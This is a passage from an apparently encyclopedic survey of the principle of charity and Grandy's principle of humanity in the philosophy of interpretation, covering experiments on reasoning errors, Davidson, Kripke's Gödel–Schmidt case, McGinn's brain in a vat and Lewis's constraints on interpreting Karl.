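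A mistake can be common and still lack an explanation. In Toadvine's example, an interpreter notices that Southern Baptists continue to say God is omnipotent after admitting that omnipotence is paradoxical. He can now expect the next Baptist he meets to do the same, but he hasn't explained why any of them do it. For that he needs a psychological or sociological account of why people hold on to religious convictions. The probability score doesn't capture this difference between predicting a mistake and explaining it.

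### Experiments on human reasoning

An interpreter can explain some mistakes by pointing to habits of bad reasoning, but some philosophers doubted that people could have such habits. Stich's *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (1985) defends the psychologists who claimed to have found them. In one of its examples, Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird showed people four cards, each with one half covered. Card A had a circle on the left, card B had an empty left half, card C had a circle on the right, and card D had an empty right half. The subjects had to say which covered halves they needed to see to find out whether every card with a circle on the left also had one on the right.

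The answer is A and D, because only a card with a circle on the left and none on the right would break the rule. In one group of 128 university students, five got it right. The most common wrong answers were "A and C" and "only A".

A charitable interpreter might suppose the students had understood the question differently. If they took "if" to mean "if and only if", they would have needed to see all four cards, so this reading doesn't justify either common answer. Those who chose only A may have thought the question was about cards on which they could already see a circle on the left. But when these subjects uncovered A and D, they found a circle under each cover. Many then agreed that card D made the rule false, and still insisted they had only needed to see A. They evidently thought the rule applied to card D, so they had made a mistake in reasoning.

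They could also reason well with "if" in other settings. Another experiment used envelopes and the rule that if an envelope is sealed, it has a fivepenny stamp on it. This time 22 of 24 subjects chose correctly. An interpreter therefore has good reason to think people understand "if" but are bad at applying it to abstract shapes.

Daniel Dennett argued that we can't coherently describe irrational beliefs, because treating someone as a believer means treating her as rational. Stich replies that we describe such beliefs easily. The students who chose A and C believed they had to see those cards, and they understood what the experimenters were asking. Stich proposes that when we attribute beliefs to someone, we assume she is like us in relevant ways. We can then take her to have made mistakes we can imagine making ourselves. We doubt an interpretation that attributes a blatant contradiction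 to her, because we can't imagine believing one. Stich's proposal is very close to Grandy's principle, but he offers it as an account of how we ordinarily talk about belief.

Thagard and Nisbett (1983), in *Rationality and Charity*, turn a similar idea into a rule for social scientists. They set out five strengths of charity. The weakest is not to assume in advance that people are irrational, and the strongest is never to interpret them as irrational. They defend the middle one, which lets us judge someone irrational only if we have an empirically justified account of what she is doing instead of following the correct rule.

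In one experiment, people compared a hospital with 15 births a day to one with 45. They thought an unusual proportion of boys was no more likely at the smaller hospital. But if boys and girls are equally likely, at least 60 per cent of the babies will be boys on about 30 per cent of days at the smaller hospital and on about 12 per cent at the larger one. People in other studies also neglected sample size, so an interpreter has independent grounds for attributing this mistake.

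Stich's example of the Republican lawyer shows how such an account can predict a mistake. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people personality profiles and asked how likely each person was to belong to various groups. If one set of subjects thought a man unlikely to be a lawyer but likely to be a Republican, another set would judge him moderately likely to be a Republican lawyer. But he can't be more likely to be a Republican lawyer than a lawyer. Kahneman and Tversky suggested that people judge how closely the man resembles a typical lawyer and a typical Republican, and then average the two. If, to use invented figures, they gave him a 10 per cent chance of being a lawyer and a 70 per cent chance of being a Republican, they would give him a 40 per cent chance of being a Republican lawyer. Different people made the two kinds of judgement, so the result shows that people used a bad method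 of estimating probabilities, but not that any one person held contradictory beliefs.

Jonathan Cohen defended human rationality differently. He argued that our standards of reasoning rest on human intuitions, so normal people must have an underlying ability that matches those standards, even if they often slip when they use it, much as linguists say about grammar. Thagard and Nisbett answer that everyone learns the grammar of their language, but students without statistical training differ greatly in how well they reason about probability, and training improves them. Standards of inference have also improved over the past 400 years, whereas it makes little sense to say that English grammar has. An interpreter who follows the principle of humanity can accept either view, since a slip or a bad rule can explain an error. But to predict the person's next answer, he needs to know which of the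 two he is dealing with.

Thagard and Nisbett also apply their rule to contradictions, which Quine blamed on bad translation. They reply that a translator may have so much evidence about "and" and "not" from other sentences that he should keep his translation and accept that the speaker has contradicted herself. Hegel, for example, wrote that a moving thing is here and not here at the same moment. Nobody doubts what the German words for "and" and "not" mean, and Hegel said this because he thought Zeno's paradoxes showed that motion is contradictory.

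Their example of the Nuer, a people of East Africa, is less convincing. The Nuer reportedly say that swamp light is spirit but deny that spirit is swamp light, which would be inconsistent if "is" expressed identity. But we say that whales are mammals and deny that mammals are whales without contradicting ourselves. The Nuer may be using "is" in the same way.

Explanations of error should also have independent evidence behind them. Thagard and Nisbett complain that when people bet badly in experiments, critics defend them by saying that they were betting for amusement or self-esteem. That may be true, but Thagard and Nisbett want independent evidence for it. Likewise, an interpreter who attributes Paul's error to a lapse of memory explains little without some other sign of the lapse.

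### How far Davidson's charity differs

*Charity and Humanity in the Philosophy of Language* (*Praxis*, 2008) argues that Grandy's criticisms succeed against the principle he found in Quine but not against Davidson's refined version. The party example supports this. Davidson told interpreters to allow for explicable error. Under his principle of correspondence, as Lander University summarises it, interpreters look for the feature of the world that we "would be responding to under similar circumstance". In Paul's place, we would be responding to the man in front of us.

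The criticism may not succeed even against Quine. Siantonas doubts that Quine ever wanted to maximise truth. Jackman points out that Quine's later advice was to "save the obvious". A translator should translate sentences that are obvious to the speakers into sentences of his own language that are true and, if possible, obvious too. The man in the garden isn't obvious to anyone arriving at the party, so this advice gives an interpreter no reason to think that Paul means him.

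Jackman's version of charity aims at truth, but it can also explain what Paul means. It applies to everything a speaker is committed to, and gives more weight to the commitments she would keep if she found that they conflicted with others. Paul presumably also thinks that the man with a martini is in front of him. If he learned that no philosopher was in front of him, he would probably decide that the man was not a philosopher, and still think he had been talking about the man he could see. Because that commitment has more weight, he refers to that man. The party example therefore counts against an interpreter who tries to make a single remark true, but much less against one who considers everything the speaker thinks.

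A larger difference appears when someone's evidence is misleading on a whole subject. Davidson doubts that the ancients really believed the earth was flat. Siantonas replies that the belief was not unreasonable before people had good evidence against it, such as the different stars that travellers see from distant places. He adds that Aristotle argued against earlier thinkers who held it, including Anaximenes and Democritus. An interpreter who follows the principle of humanity can easily attribute the belief to them, because he asks what he would have thought with their evidence and may well conclude that he would have thought the earth was flat.

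Davidson could reach the same conclusion by treating the ancients' mistake as explicable. But he also wanted charity to show that most of anyone's beliefs must be true. Suppose a boy's guardians lie to him for years about the date, the country he lives in and who his parents are. If Davidson allows every mistake that this upbringing would explain, he has to accept that the boy may be wrong about most of what he has heard from other people. Davidson can still draw the more limited conclusion that the boy is usually right about the chairs and tables in front of him. As Davidson allows more explicable error, his policy becomes more like the principle of humanity and gives him a weaker argument against the sceptic.

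The two principles also differ over how rational an agent has to be. Davidson holds that a believer must be largely rational, a view Gibson (2010) calls "normativism" in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*. Humanity requires only that she reason roughly as we do. If people generally reason badly about probability, then an interpretation on which Mira does too is good by Grandy's standard. Davidson can accept such mistakes, but he can't accept that a believer might be thoroughly irrational. In everyday interpretation, then, his refined charity and Grandy's humanity will usually lead to the same result, but they differ much more over what they rule out as impossible.

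### Whether content depends on the interpreter

Grandy's principle compares the agent with "us", so the interpretation it favours can depend on who is interpreting. Suppose Mira has said that an unusual proportion of boys is just as likely at the large hospital as at the small one. An interpreter who has never studied statistics would have said the same, so he attributes that mistaken belief to her. A statistician finds it hard to imagine believing this, so he decides that by "unusual" she means unusual by each hospital's own record, which would make what she said true.

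If the principle of humanity determined what Mira believed, her beliefs would vary with the interpreter, just as they would if agreement with him determined them. The untrained interpreter could change what she believed by taking a course in statistics, even though nothing about Mira herself would have changed. Thagard and Nisbett report that such training does improve people's reasoning, so he might well come to find her mistake as baffling as the statistician does.

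This is a serious objection only if the principle of humanity is supposed to determine what an agent believes. Grandy was mainly concerned with how to translate, and he left readers to decide how much his principle bears on what makes a translation correct. If the principle is only practical advice, the statistician has used a poor model. He could test the model by asking Mira whether the small hospital will have more days on which at least 60 per cent of the babies are boys. If she says no, he has misunderstood her.

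Someone who wants the principle of humanity to determine content has to specify whom the agent should resemble. Henderson offers a way to do this by having the interpreter rely on the best available theory of how people think instead of his own habits. The statistician can know from experiments that people neglect sample size, though he doesn't himself. Both interpreters should then agree about Mira. But Henderson accepts that an interpreter tests his translation and his psychological theory together. If Mira does something unexpected, the interpreter can revise either the beliefs he attributes to her or his theory of how she reasons. Two interpreters might make different revisions that both fit everything she did, and then the principle would not settle which of them was right.

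### Interpreting minds unlike ours

According to Siantonas, Grandy was not concerned with radical translation, so he could often assume that the speaker was much like himself. That assumption is safe enough with Paul, but an experiment that Stich describes for another purpose suggests that it is less useful with an animal. John Garcia and his colleagues gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavour, then made them sick with radiation. After a single episode, the rats strongly avoided anything with that flavour. Other laboratories found the same effect when the radiation came up to 12 hours after the meal. The rats did not come to avoid the cage where they had eaten, or pellets of a particular size.

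Stich says that the rat behaves as though it believes that anything with that taste will make it deathly ill, but he leaves open whether this is really a belief. Our own experience suggests two answers. Someone who has been ill after eating oysters may believe that oysters make her ill. Someone else may know that her illness came from a virus and still feel sick at the sight of an oyster. An interpreter who uses himself as a model could describe the rat in either way, and the principle of humanity doesn't determine which of the two people the rat resembles.

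Some minds may have parts that no interpreter can imagine from the inside. Gibson uses Freud's account of infantile wish-fulfilment to describe a module, a component of the mind that works largely by its own rules. He argues that its processes would be too irrational to satisfy the principle of charity. His argument requires only that a mind with such a module is scientifically possible, not that Freud was right. An interpreter who followed Grandy would do badly with the module if he could not imagine reasoning that way. Henderson's interpreter could do better if he had a well-tested theory of how the module worked.

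When interpreting another human being, an interpreter can begin from a great deal that he already knows about people. With an unfamiliar kind of mind, he would not start with a theory of the mistakes the agent tends to make, and to learn what they were he would first have to work out some of what she believed. He would have to fall back on Henderson's first stage and assume that she was mostly right about things in plain view. If she misperceived where things were, he would misread her at first, and would have to discover his error from the way she reached for them.

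## The objection from the agent's own point of view

An interpreter who assumes that a stranger is mostly right about things in plain view has to rely on his own idea of what is there. Critics of charity say that he thereby replaces the stranger's view of the world with his own.

1. An interpretation of an agent is correct only if it fits how things are for her.
2. An interpreter who maximises agreement chooses an interpretation by how things are for him.
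3. How things are for him can differ from how things are for her.
4. So he will sometimes attribute attitudes to her that she does not have.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow. An interpreter who relies on his own view might still happen to arrive at the agent's every time, just as a man who chooses his keys by colour might always pick the right one, although colour has nothing to do with locks. The critic therefore needs cases in which the interpreter's own view leads him to a wrong answer.

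### The premises

Premise 1 is trivial if "how things are for her" just means what she believes and wants. It becomes a real requirement if the phrase means her evidence, her way of conceiving of things, or her standards of reasoning and value. The premise can't require that she would agree with the interpretation. If a man says he isn't jealous but checks his wife's phone every evening, an interpreter may reasonably conclude that he is jealous.

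A more serious doubt about premise 1 is that what people mean can depend on facts they don't know. Tyler Burge described a man who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. Arthritis is a disease of the joints, so the man is wrong if he means by "arthritis" what everyone else does, but right if the word means whatever would make his own beliefs true, which would be some wider class of ailments. Burge thinks he means arthritis. Jackman replies that this answer does fit the man's own outlook, because he intends to speak as others do. When a doctor corrects him, he says he was wrong about his thigh, not that he was using a word of his own. If he hears a doctor say that calcium supplements promote arthritis, he believes it, which makes sense only if he thinks they both mean the same disease. Premise 1 can therefore stand, as long as an agent's view includes things she has never put into words.

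Against premise 2, a defender of charity can say that the rule is to interpret the agent as believing what is true, not what the interpreter believes. This answers the complaint about the interpreter's opinions, because the standard is then the facts. But the agent may not know those facts, in which case they are no more part of her point of view than the interpreter's opinions are.

Hardly anyone would deny premise 3. In a 1983 essay reprinted in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001), Davidson limits how large the difference can be. He says that if a speaker departed too far from consistency and correctness, there would be "no common ground" for judging whether she agreed with us. The critic can accept this, because a difference over a single belief is enough for his argument.

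### Gödel and Schmidt

The philosopher Saul Kripke invented a case in which someone's beliefs are true of a man she has never heard of. Kurt Gödel is famous for proving that arithmetic is incomplete, which means roughly that no consistent set of axioms is enough to prove every truth about numbers. Kripke imagines that Gödel stole the proof from an unknown man called Schmidt.

Suppose a student, Hana, has read about Gödel only in a quiz book. She believes that he proved arithmetic incomplete, that he thought of using numbers as codes for sentences, and that he worked on the proof for years. If Gödel stole the proof from Schmidt, all three beliefs are false of Gödel and true of Schmidt. Her belief that the man was called "Gödel" is true only of Gödel. Wilson's rule selects whoever makes most of her statements true, so it implies that she has been talking about Schmidt. Kripke thinks she has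 been talking about Gödel and is wrong about him, and many philosophers agree.

An interpreter who favours truth over agreement does no better here. A belief about Schmidt would be true whether or not anyone knew the facts, so this interpreter would attribute it to Hana. But she has no evidence that Schmidt ever lived. Her evidence is a sentence in a quiz book, whose author relied on other books, whose authors relied in the end on people who were talking about Gödel. She had no way of forming a belief about Schmidt, just as Paul had no way of forming his supposed belief about the man in the garden.

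Davidson also held that causes help to fix what a belief is about, but his theory differs from Kripke's. On Kripke's theory, a causal history that a speaker may know nothing about connects a name with its bearer. Davidson says that this makes systematic error more likely, whereas his own theory makes it less likely because it identifies the object of a belief with its cause. This doesn't settle which man Hana's belief is about, since both are among its causes. Without Schmidt there would have been no proof, and without Gödel nobody would have published it under that name. Davidson also says that his method applies directly, at best, to sentences like "It's raining", which a speaker accepts or rejects as her surroundings change, and Hana's sentence about Gödel isn't of that kind.

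### Letting the agent decide which beliefs to keep

Jackman's version of charity, which covers all of a speaker's commitments, gives the right answer about Hana. She takes it for granted that she can learn about a man from a book only if information about him somehow reached its author. Many of her other beliefs depend on this, including her beliefs about Napoleon and yesterday's news, so she would give up three beliefs about a proof before this one. If she heard about the theft, she would say that Gödel was a fraud. Jackman treats the Greek philosopher Thales in the same way. We find it obvious that "Thales" can't refer to some hermit nobody ever heard of, even if everything we believe about Thales happens to be true of the hermit.

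The interpreter needs evidence that a speaker has this commitment. If another student, on hearing of the theft, would say that she had meant Schmidt all along, then on Jackman's account Kripke's answer would be wrong for her.

Jackman uses cases like this to argue that charity captures the agent's point of view, which amounts to denying premise 2. He begins with how people interpret themselves. Whenever someone settles a conflict among her own commitments, she ends up treating the most entrenched ones as true. To understand her, Jackman says, an interpreter should try to match the interpretation she would give of herself if she knew everything the interpreter knows. The interpreter then counts as mistakes only the beliefs she would give up herself if she had that knowledge.

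An interpreter can be misinformed, as the man who thought that all the animals in the pond were frogs was, but Jackman assumes for simplicity that the interpreter has an accurate picture of the world. Jackman raises another difficulty himself. Suppose someone points at a salamander and says, "That is a lizard." She would call it a salamander if she knew what we know, but she doesn't believe now that it is one. Jackman answers that people interpret their past selves as well as their present ones. Once she learns that the animal is a salamander, she can say that she used to think it was a lizard. An interpreter should therefore ask a better-informed Hana whom she was talking about and what she thought of him then, not what she thinks of him now.

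### Hesperus and Phosphorus

An interpreter can be right about which object an agent has in mind and still misunderstand how she thinks of it. The ancient Greeks called the bright star in the evening sky Hesperus and the bright star in the morning sky Phosphorus before they learned that both were the planet Venus. Suppose a shepherd called Thea hasn't learned this and accepts the three sentences in the table. On the whole-planet reading, both of her names refer to Venus. On the appearances reading, "Hesperus" refers to Venus during its evening appearances and "Phosphorus" to Venus during its morning ones, much as "the young Churchill" refers to Churchill in one part of his life.

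| Thea's sentence | Whole-planet reading | Appearances reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Hesperus shines in the evening" | True | True |
| "Phosphorus shines in the morning" | True | True |
| "Hesperus is not Phosphorus" | False | True |

An interpreter who counts true sentences will choose the appearances reading, but Thea thinks there are two bodies in the sky, each of which goes on existing when she can't see it. If we ask her how many planets there are, she says six, where a Greek astronomer would say five. If someone tells her that Hesperus is about to pass behind the moon, she won't expect anything to happen to Phosphorus. The appearances reading removes her false denial that Hesperus is Phosphorus, but it also leaves out what she believes about the two bodies she thinks she sees.

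A charitable interpreter can avoid this in several ways. He can consider what Thea says about the number of planets, in which case he can keep the appearances reading only by finding a strange meaning for "six" or "planet" too. He can follow Davidson and attribute to her a mistake that is easy to explain. Or, like Jackman, he can ask what she would say if she learned the truth. She would probably say that she had mistaken one planet for two, which supports the whole-planet reading.

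Even then he needs to describe her mistake. If he reports that Thea believes Venus is not Venus, he turns an error in astronomy into an absurdity, and if he refuses to attribute absurdities, he has to leave the belief out. He would do better to say that she thinks of Venus both as the star she sees at dusk and as the star she sees at dawn, and believes that these are two stars. But charity gives him no reason to prefer this report. Both reports have her names refer to Venus, so they make the same two sentences true and the same one false, and he cannot choose between them by counting truths.

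### An agent with other standards

Some mathematicians reason by rules that most of their colleagues reject. Consider the claim that there are irrational numbers *a* and *b* for which *a*^*b* is rational. A short proof begins with the number √2^√2. If it is rational, we can let both *a* and *b* be √2. If it is irrational, we can let *a* be √2^√2 and *b* be √2, because then

*a*^*b* = (√2^√2)^√2 = √2^2 = 2.

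Either way, such a pair exists. Mathematicians called intuitionists reject this proof because it doesn't identify the pair. The proof relies on the assumption that √2^√2 is either rational or not, and intuitionists won't assert "*p* or not *p*" until they have a way of proving one or the other.

Davidson tells the interpreter to read his own logic into the speaker's thoughts, including the logic of "all" and "some". Suppose Ada, an intuitionist, often refuses to accept sentences of the form "*p* or not *p*". The interpreter could take her "or" to mean that someone can prove at least one of the two statements. Her refusals then seem right to him, since nobody knows how to prove or refute many statements, and the disagreement disappears. But Ada thinks they still disagree. She says that his proof is no good and would mark it wrong in an examination. Some logicians would accept the translation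 anyway and say that the two sides mean different things by "or", so Ada supports the critic less firmly than Hana does.

Differences in value can mislead an interpreter in a similar way. A monk might, for example, be fasting beside a full larder. An interpreter who assumes that the monk shares his own desires may attribute to him the false belief that the food has gone bad, in order to avoid attributing an unfamiliar desire.

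### McGinn on contact and error

Colin McGinn, a British philosopher, attacked Davidson's principle in two papers. The first, published in 1977, was about relational beliefs, which connect a believer with a particular object. The ancients had a relational belief about the earth if they believed, *of the earth*, that it was flat. Davidson doubted that they did, because they got so much astronomy wrong. McGinn argued that contact with an object can be enough for someone to have beliefs about it, however false those beliefs are. On his view, the ancients could have been wrong about all of astronomy and still had beliefs about the earth, because they lived on it and saw it every day. Jackman describes the paper as an early and influential argument that charity conflicts with externalism, the view that what we mean depends partly on our surroundings.

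However, contact does not seem quite enough. A farmer who looks at the ground and says "This is flat" is in contact with his field, the plain around it and the planet. If he means the field, he may well be right. He can mean the planet only if he has some thought that picks it out, such as that all the fields and seas lie on it. Davidson can fairly say that the farmer then has a true belief about the planet. But one or two true beliefs would be enough for that, and Davidson needed most of the farmer's beliefs to be true.

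McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, extended the attack to notional beliefs, for which the agent and the interpreter must share concepts. Believing that something is round, for instance, requires the concept of roundness. He argued that if interpretation were charitable by nature, the traditional doubts about the external world and other minds would not arise, which he thought absurd.

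Davidson accepts the conclusion that McGinn calls absurd and regards it as a merit of his theory, so the argument is unlikely to persuade him. But it does show a drawback of the theory. People have worried for centuries that their senses might deceive them, and they seem to understand what they are worried about. It would be surprising if reflection on how to interpret strangers could show that the worry was groundless. Siantonas explains that McGinn is not a sceptic himself but doubts that anyone can answer the sceptic so easily.

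### Assigning experience before belief

McGinn's main example is a brain in a vat, stimulated by electrodes so that everything seems normal to it. Siantonas describes how, according to McGinn, Davidson would have to interpret it. Suppose that a device turns the brain's activity into speech, and the brain says, "There is a round red thing before me." There is never a round red thing there when it says this, but an electrode is always sending *n* volts into its occipital lobe, the part of the brain most concerned with vision. Davidson's interpreter goes by when the speaker holds the sentence true, so he concludes that it means an electrode is sending *n* volts into the speaker's occipital lobe. On this interpretation, even the brain in the vat is right about its surroundings.

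McGinn then imagines that the brain has a twin in an ordinary human body, with exactly the same neurons firing. The twin says the same words and is thinking about something round and red. McGinn accepts that surroundings make some difference to what people think, but he can't believe that two identical brains could have thoughts as different as these. He proposes that an interpreter should work in another order:

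1. Use what he knows about the agent's perceptual system to find out what experiences she has. These give her a basic stock of concepts, such as *red*, *round* and *in front of*.
2. Assume that she generally trusts her experiences.
3. Attribute beliefs and meanings that fit those experiences and that trust.

On this method, the brain has an experience as of a round red thing, trusts it, and falsely believes there is a round red thing in front of it. McGinn needs the assumption of trust because experience alone doesn't determine belief. Someone who thinks he is dreaming can have the same experience without believing that anything round is there.

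McGinn begins with the agent's evidence and allows her to be wrong about nearly everything. He is less successful at allowing for her own standards, since he assumes that she treats her senses much as we treat ours. He says that a person who systematically distrusts her own experience is not interpretable, but that this doesn't make her impossible. His method is therefore a way of finding out what people believe, and can't be what makes it true that they believe it.

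It is also unclear how the interpreter knows what the brain's experiences are of. He can compare the brain with its twin, in whom the same brain states usually occur when something round and red is nearby. But then he is relying on the causes of the twin's experiences, much as Davidson would. If the brain had grown in its vat and no embodied creature resembled it, he would have nothing to compare it with. McGinn could still say that the brain had an experience as of something red, but only if he held that experiences have their content whatever causes them.

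### Davidson's replies

In the 1983 essay that McGinn was attacking, Davidson had already argued against starting from experience. He says that sensations cause beliefs but can't justify them, because only another belief can be a reason for a belief. He also objects to Quine's idea that sensory stimulation fixes the meaning of sentences like "Gavagai". If the world around a speaker were completely different but her stimulations stayed the same, then on Quine's theory she would be wrong about most things even though her interpreter had understood her correctly. Davidson rejects the theory because it allows this, but McGinn thinks a good theory should allow it, so neither has given the other a reason to change his mind.

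Greimann argues in *Davidson's Criticism of the proximal theory of meaning* that this objection to Quine is unsound, but that Quine's theory fails for a related reason. The theory implies that the truth of "Snow is white" depends entirely on the speaker and not on snow. McGinn's method doesn't have this consequence, because it attributes to the brain a belief about a round red thing in front of it, and whether that belief is true depends on what is in front of it.

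By 2001 Davidson wanted to correct the impression that he had left no room for experience. He wrote that perceiving that it is snowing normally means being caused by the falling snow, through the senses, to believe that it is snowing. Sensations play a part, but they are not the perceiver's evidence for the belief. If he is right, an interpreter does not need to identify a person's experience and then ask whether she trusts it.

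Davidson had also come to think that nobody can have thoughts without communicating with someone else. When two people respond to the same thing and to each other's responses, their thoughts are about the thing they both respond to. He called this triangulation. It follows that a brain that had never communicated with anyone would have no beliefs. Davidson could then reject the translation about electrodes, but he would have to say that the brain believes nothing while its twin, whose neurons are firing in exactly the same way, believes a great deal.

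### Two meanings of "in her place"

The principle of humanity seems the obvious remedy, since under it the interpreter imagines himself in the agent's place. Whether it helps depends on how much of his own outlook he sets aside. Jackman notes that Lewis's version of charity is equivocal here, requiring Karl to believe and desire what we do, or perhaps what we would "in his place". The phrase "in his place" can itself mean two things, depending on whether the interpreter uses his own concepts and standards or Karl's.

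| What the interpreter asks | Evidence | Concepts | Standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do I believe? | His | His | His |
| What would I believe in her place? | Hers | His | His |
| What would she, with her standards, believe there? | Hers | Hers | Hers |

Recall the two passengers whose train was late two mornings running. Suppose that each starts with no idea whether the train is usually late, and has since seen it late on *m* of *n* mornings. One simple rule for the probability that it will be late tomorrow is

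(*m* + *k*/2) / (*n* + *k*),

where *k* measures how cautious the passenger is. The higher *k* is, the more mornings it takes to move her far from one half. Nadia has a *k* of 0.5, so after two late trains she thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of a third. Her interpreter has a *k* of 18. He knows exactly what she has seen, imagines having seen it himself, and concludes that she puts the chance at 55 per cent. The next morning she takes a much slower bus. Since he can't explain this by her opinion of the train, he decides that she must like buses. He has taken full account of her evidence and is still wrong about both what she believes and what she wants.

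Asking "What would I believe in her place?" solves the problem with Hana. With only the quiz book to go on, the interpreter would have beliefs about Gödel and none about Schmidt. The question only partly works for Thea. If the interpreter forgets what he has learned about Venus and imagines only what she has seen, he will also suppose there are two bodies, but he will think of them as planets circling the sun, whereas Thea may think of them as lamps that two gods carry across the sky. If she leaves oil on a hilltop for Hesperus, he won't know why. The question doesn't help at all with Ada. She and her interpreter have read the same proof, so when he imagines having her evidence, he still finds the proof convincing.

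The interpreter has to know Ada's or Nadia's standards before he can ask what she would believe by them. He can learn something about Nadia's standards from her other habits. After two good lunches at a café she recommends it to everyone, and after one bad haircut she changes her hairdresser. A low *k* would explain all of this, but only if he assumes that she is about equally cautious about trains, cafés and hairdressers. Otherwise, he could choose a new *k* for each subject and fit almost anything she did.

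An interpreter who lets the agent have her own standards also has to give up Grandy's way of excluding bizarre interpretations, which is to reject them just because he wouldn't reason that way himself. He needs another reason to reject them, and some philosophers, including Siantonas, look for one in what the agent is in a position to know.

### What the interpreter and the agent have to share

*Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* discusses more generally whether an interpreter's own perspective helps to determine what an agent's thoughts are about. It classifies theories of content by grammatical person. First-person theories base content on what experience is like for the subject, and third-person theories base it on causal connections that a scientist could observe. Interpretationism is perhaps a second-person theory, since on some versions the correct attributions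 are those an ideal interpreter would make.

The paper argues that the limits of an interpreter's knowledge do not limit what an agent can think. Bees can see ultraviolet light, which is invisible to us. If creatures otherwise like us had eyes like bees', it would be wrong to deny them beliefs about ultraviolet colours just because we had to learn about those colours from optics.

The interpreter's interests are harder to set aside. Noam Chomsky argued that whether something counts as water depends partly on what people care about. A cup of tea has a higher proportion of H₂O than the sea does, but we call the sea water and not the tea. An interpreter who shared none of a speaker's concerns might not see why she grouped things as she did. The paper uses this point to explain Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could speak, we could not understand him. If a talking lion had one word for zebras,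 buffalo and tourists, an interpreter guided by his own interests might look for three meanings, but the correct interpretation would depend on what matters to the lion.

According to the paper, the one remaining interest that every agent has is an interest in truth. John Hawthorne pointed out that anyone interested in whether it is raining is thereby interested in whether it is *true* that it is raining. The paper concludes that interpreters can properly attribute beliefs with truth conditions, and that they need to share only a sensitivity to truth with the agent. Someone might object that one can care whether it is raining without having the concept of truth, but the paper holds that contents with truth conditions are appropriate even so. Requiring only this sensitivity avoids making belief relative to the interpreter, but it does little to help him choose between interpretations, because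 Hana is sensitive to truth whether she means Gödel or Schmidt.

Deborah Tollefsen's "reflective constraint", which the paper also discusses, is more demanding. She says an action is intelligible to us only if it makes sense to us that it made sense to the agent. An interpreter who attributes the monk's fast to spoiled food has found a reason he would act on himself. Tollefsen's constraint requires him to look for the monk's own reason and to see how it could be a reason. He might do both by seeing why someone who prized self-denial would leave the food alone.

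Tollefsen adds that we must assume the agent shares our norms of rationality. The paper treats this as an assumption the interpreter may have to revise if he finds that the agent's standards are better than his own. For example, Ada might persuade her interpreter that a proof that something exists ought to identify that thing.

### Whether an interpreter can use standards he does not hold

Davidson can still reply that the interpreter has only his own standards to go by. In the 1983 essay he said that charity directs the interpreter to read some of his own standards of truth into what the speaker holds true. In 2001 he wrote that there is no final court of appeal beyond our own standards of rationality. Even if Ada's interpreter comes to prefer her logic, he has to be persuaded by standards he already accepts.

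This is right about how the interpreter judges, but he doesn't have to attribute his own standards to the agent. Nadia's interpreter, whose own *k* is 18, can put 0.5 into the formula instead and use his own arithmetic to work out that she gives a late train a probability of 0.9. A chess teacher does something similar when she sees the best move and predicts that her pupil will play a worse one. Ada's interpreter can write down her rules of proof and use his own logic to work out which theorems follow from them.

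The interpreter's own standards still affect which interpretation he thinks the evidence supports. An interpreter as hasty as Nadia might make up his mind about her after two mornings, while a more cautious one would want to watch her for a month. They could draw different conclusions from the same record of what she did.

Davidson is also right that an interpreter can't make sense of just any behaviour. To find out how cautious Nadia is, the interpreter has to see some connection between the trains she has seen and what she does next. If, after two late trains, she was as likely to recite the alphabet as to take the bus, he would have no reason to attribute any particular standard to her. If all her behaviour were like this, Davidson would conclude that she had no beliefs. But McGinn's distinction between someone who can't be interpreted and someone who can't exist applies here too. The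 interpreter's dependence on his own standards limits what he can find out about Nadia, but it would limit what she can believe only if minds were fully interpretable, and Ellis found no independent support for that in Davidson's work.

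## Fitting the agent's dispositions and limiting what can be believed

Nadia's interpreter could find out how cautious she was only by comparing the trains she had seen with what she did next. David Lewis built his account of belief and desire from such connections between what people observe, think and do. In 1974 he stated the connections as rules for interpreting one man, Karl. From 1983 he treated them as describing what beliefs and desires normally do in people of Karl's kind.

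### Karl's reasons and Karl's evidence

Lewis proposed six constraints in 1974, two of which bear directly on belief and desire. Under the Rationalisation Principle, the beliefs and desires an interpreter attributes to Karl, the person being interpreted, must give him good reasons for his behaviour. If Karl's arm goes up, he should have beliefs and desires according to which it is good for his arm to go up. Lewis uses "behaviour" to mean bodily movement. The interpreter may start from the path Karl's fingers took across a piece of paper, but not from the fact that he signed a cheque, because nobody signs a cheque without intending to.

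Lewis uses decision theory to say what good reasons are. The interpreter lists the things Karl could have done at that moment and works out the expected utility of each, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely Karl thinks they are. What Karl did should have the highest expected utility, or tie for it. Lewis regarded decision theory as just a tidy statement of what everyone already assumes about belief, desire and choice.

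Rationalisation alone allows some absurd interpretations. Elliott discusses the philosopher Robert Williams's example of the "option-fatalist", who is always certain that there is only one thing she can do. Whatever she does has the highest expected utility because she believes she has no other option. An interpreter could explain anyone's behaviour this way. To reject the interpretation, he has to ask how a person with an ordinary life could have come to believe this.

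Lewis's Principle of Charity connects Karl's beliefs with his past. In its crude form it requires Karl to believe and desire what we do, but Lewis preferred an improved version. There must be one inductive method *M*, a rule for getting from evidence to beliefs, and one system of basic values *V*, the things people want for their own sake, such that approximately:

- *M* leads from our evidence to our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to Karl's beliefs;
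- *V* leads from our beliefs to our desires, and from Karl's beliefs to Karl's desires.

Suppose Karl grew up far inland, where everyone told him that the sea was fresh water, while we have swum in it. The same *M* leads him to believe that the sea is fresh and us to believe that it is salty. The same *V* makes thirsty people want fresh water, so if we are all thirsty on Karl's first day at the coast, he wants to drink from the sea and we don't.

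Lewis called this charity, but it is closer to Grandy's principle of humanity, because the interpreter should attribute to Karl the mistakes we would have made with his evidence, but not truths he has had no reason to believe. By 1983 Lewis himself was calling such principles "sophisticated" charity or "humanity", with a reference to Grandy. He also anticipated the objection that we would only be relying on our own opinion of what Karl ought to believe, and replied that it would be no better to rely on an opinion we don't hold.

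The improved principle takes account of Karl's evidence but leaves little room for his own standards, since *M* and *V* are ours as well as his. Nadia and her interpreter would draw very different conclusions from the same two late trains, and no single method leads to both. Lewis allowed for such differences with the word "approximately", because Karl's training may have changed his method or his values. He would have liked to build the effects of training into the principle, but we don't know from common sense what they are, so he left them out and advised us not to apply the principle too strictly. An interpreter can still learn about Nadia's hasty reasoning from Rationalisation, since taking the slow bus makes sense if she is almost sure the train will be late. But he must then weigh her choice against the presumption that she reasons as he does, and Lewis gave no rule for this.

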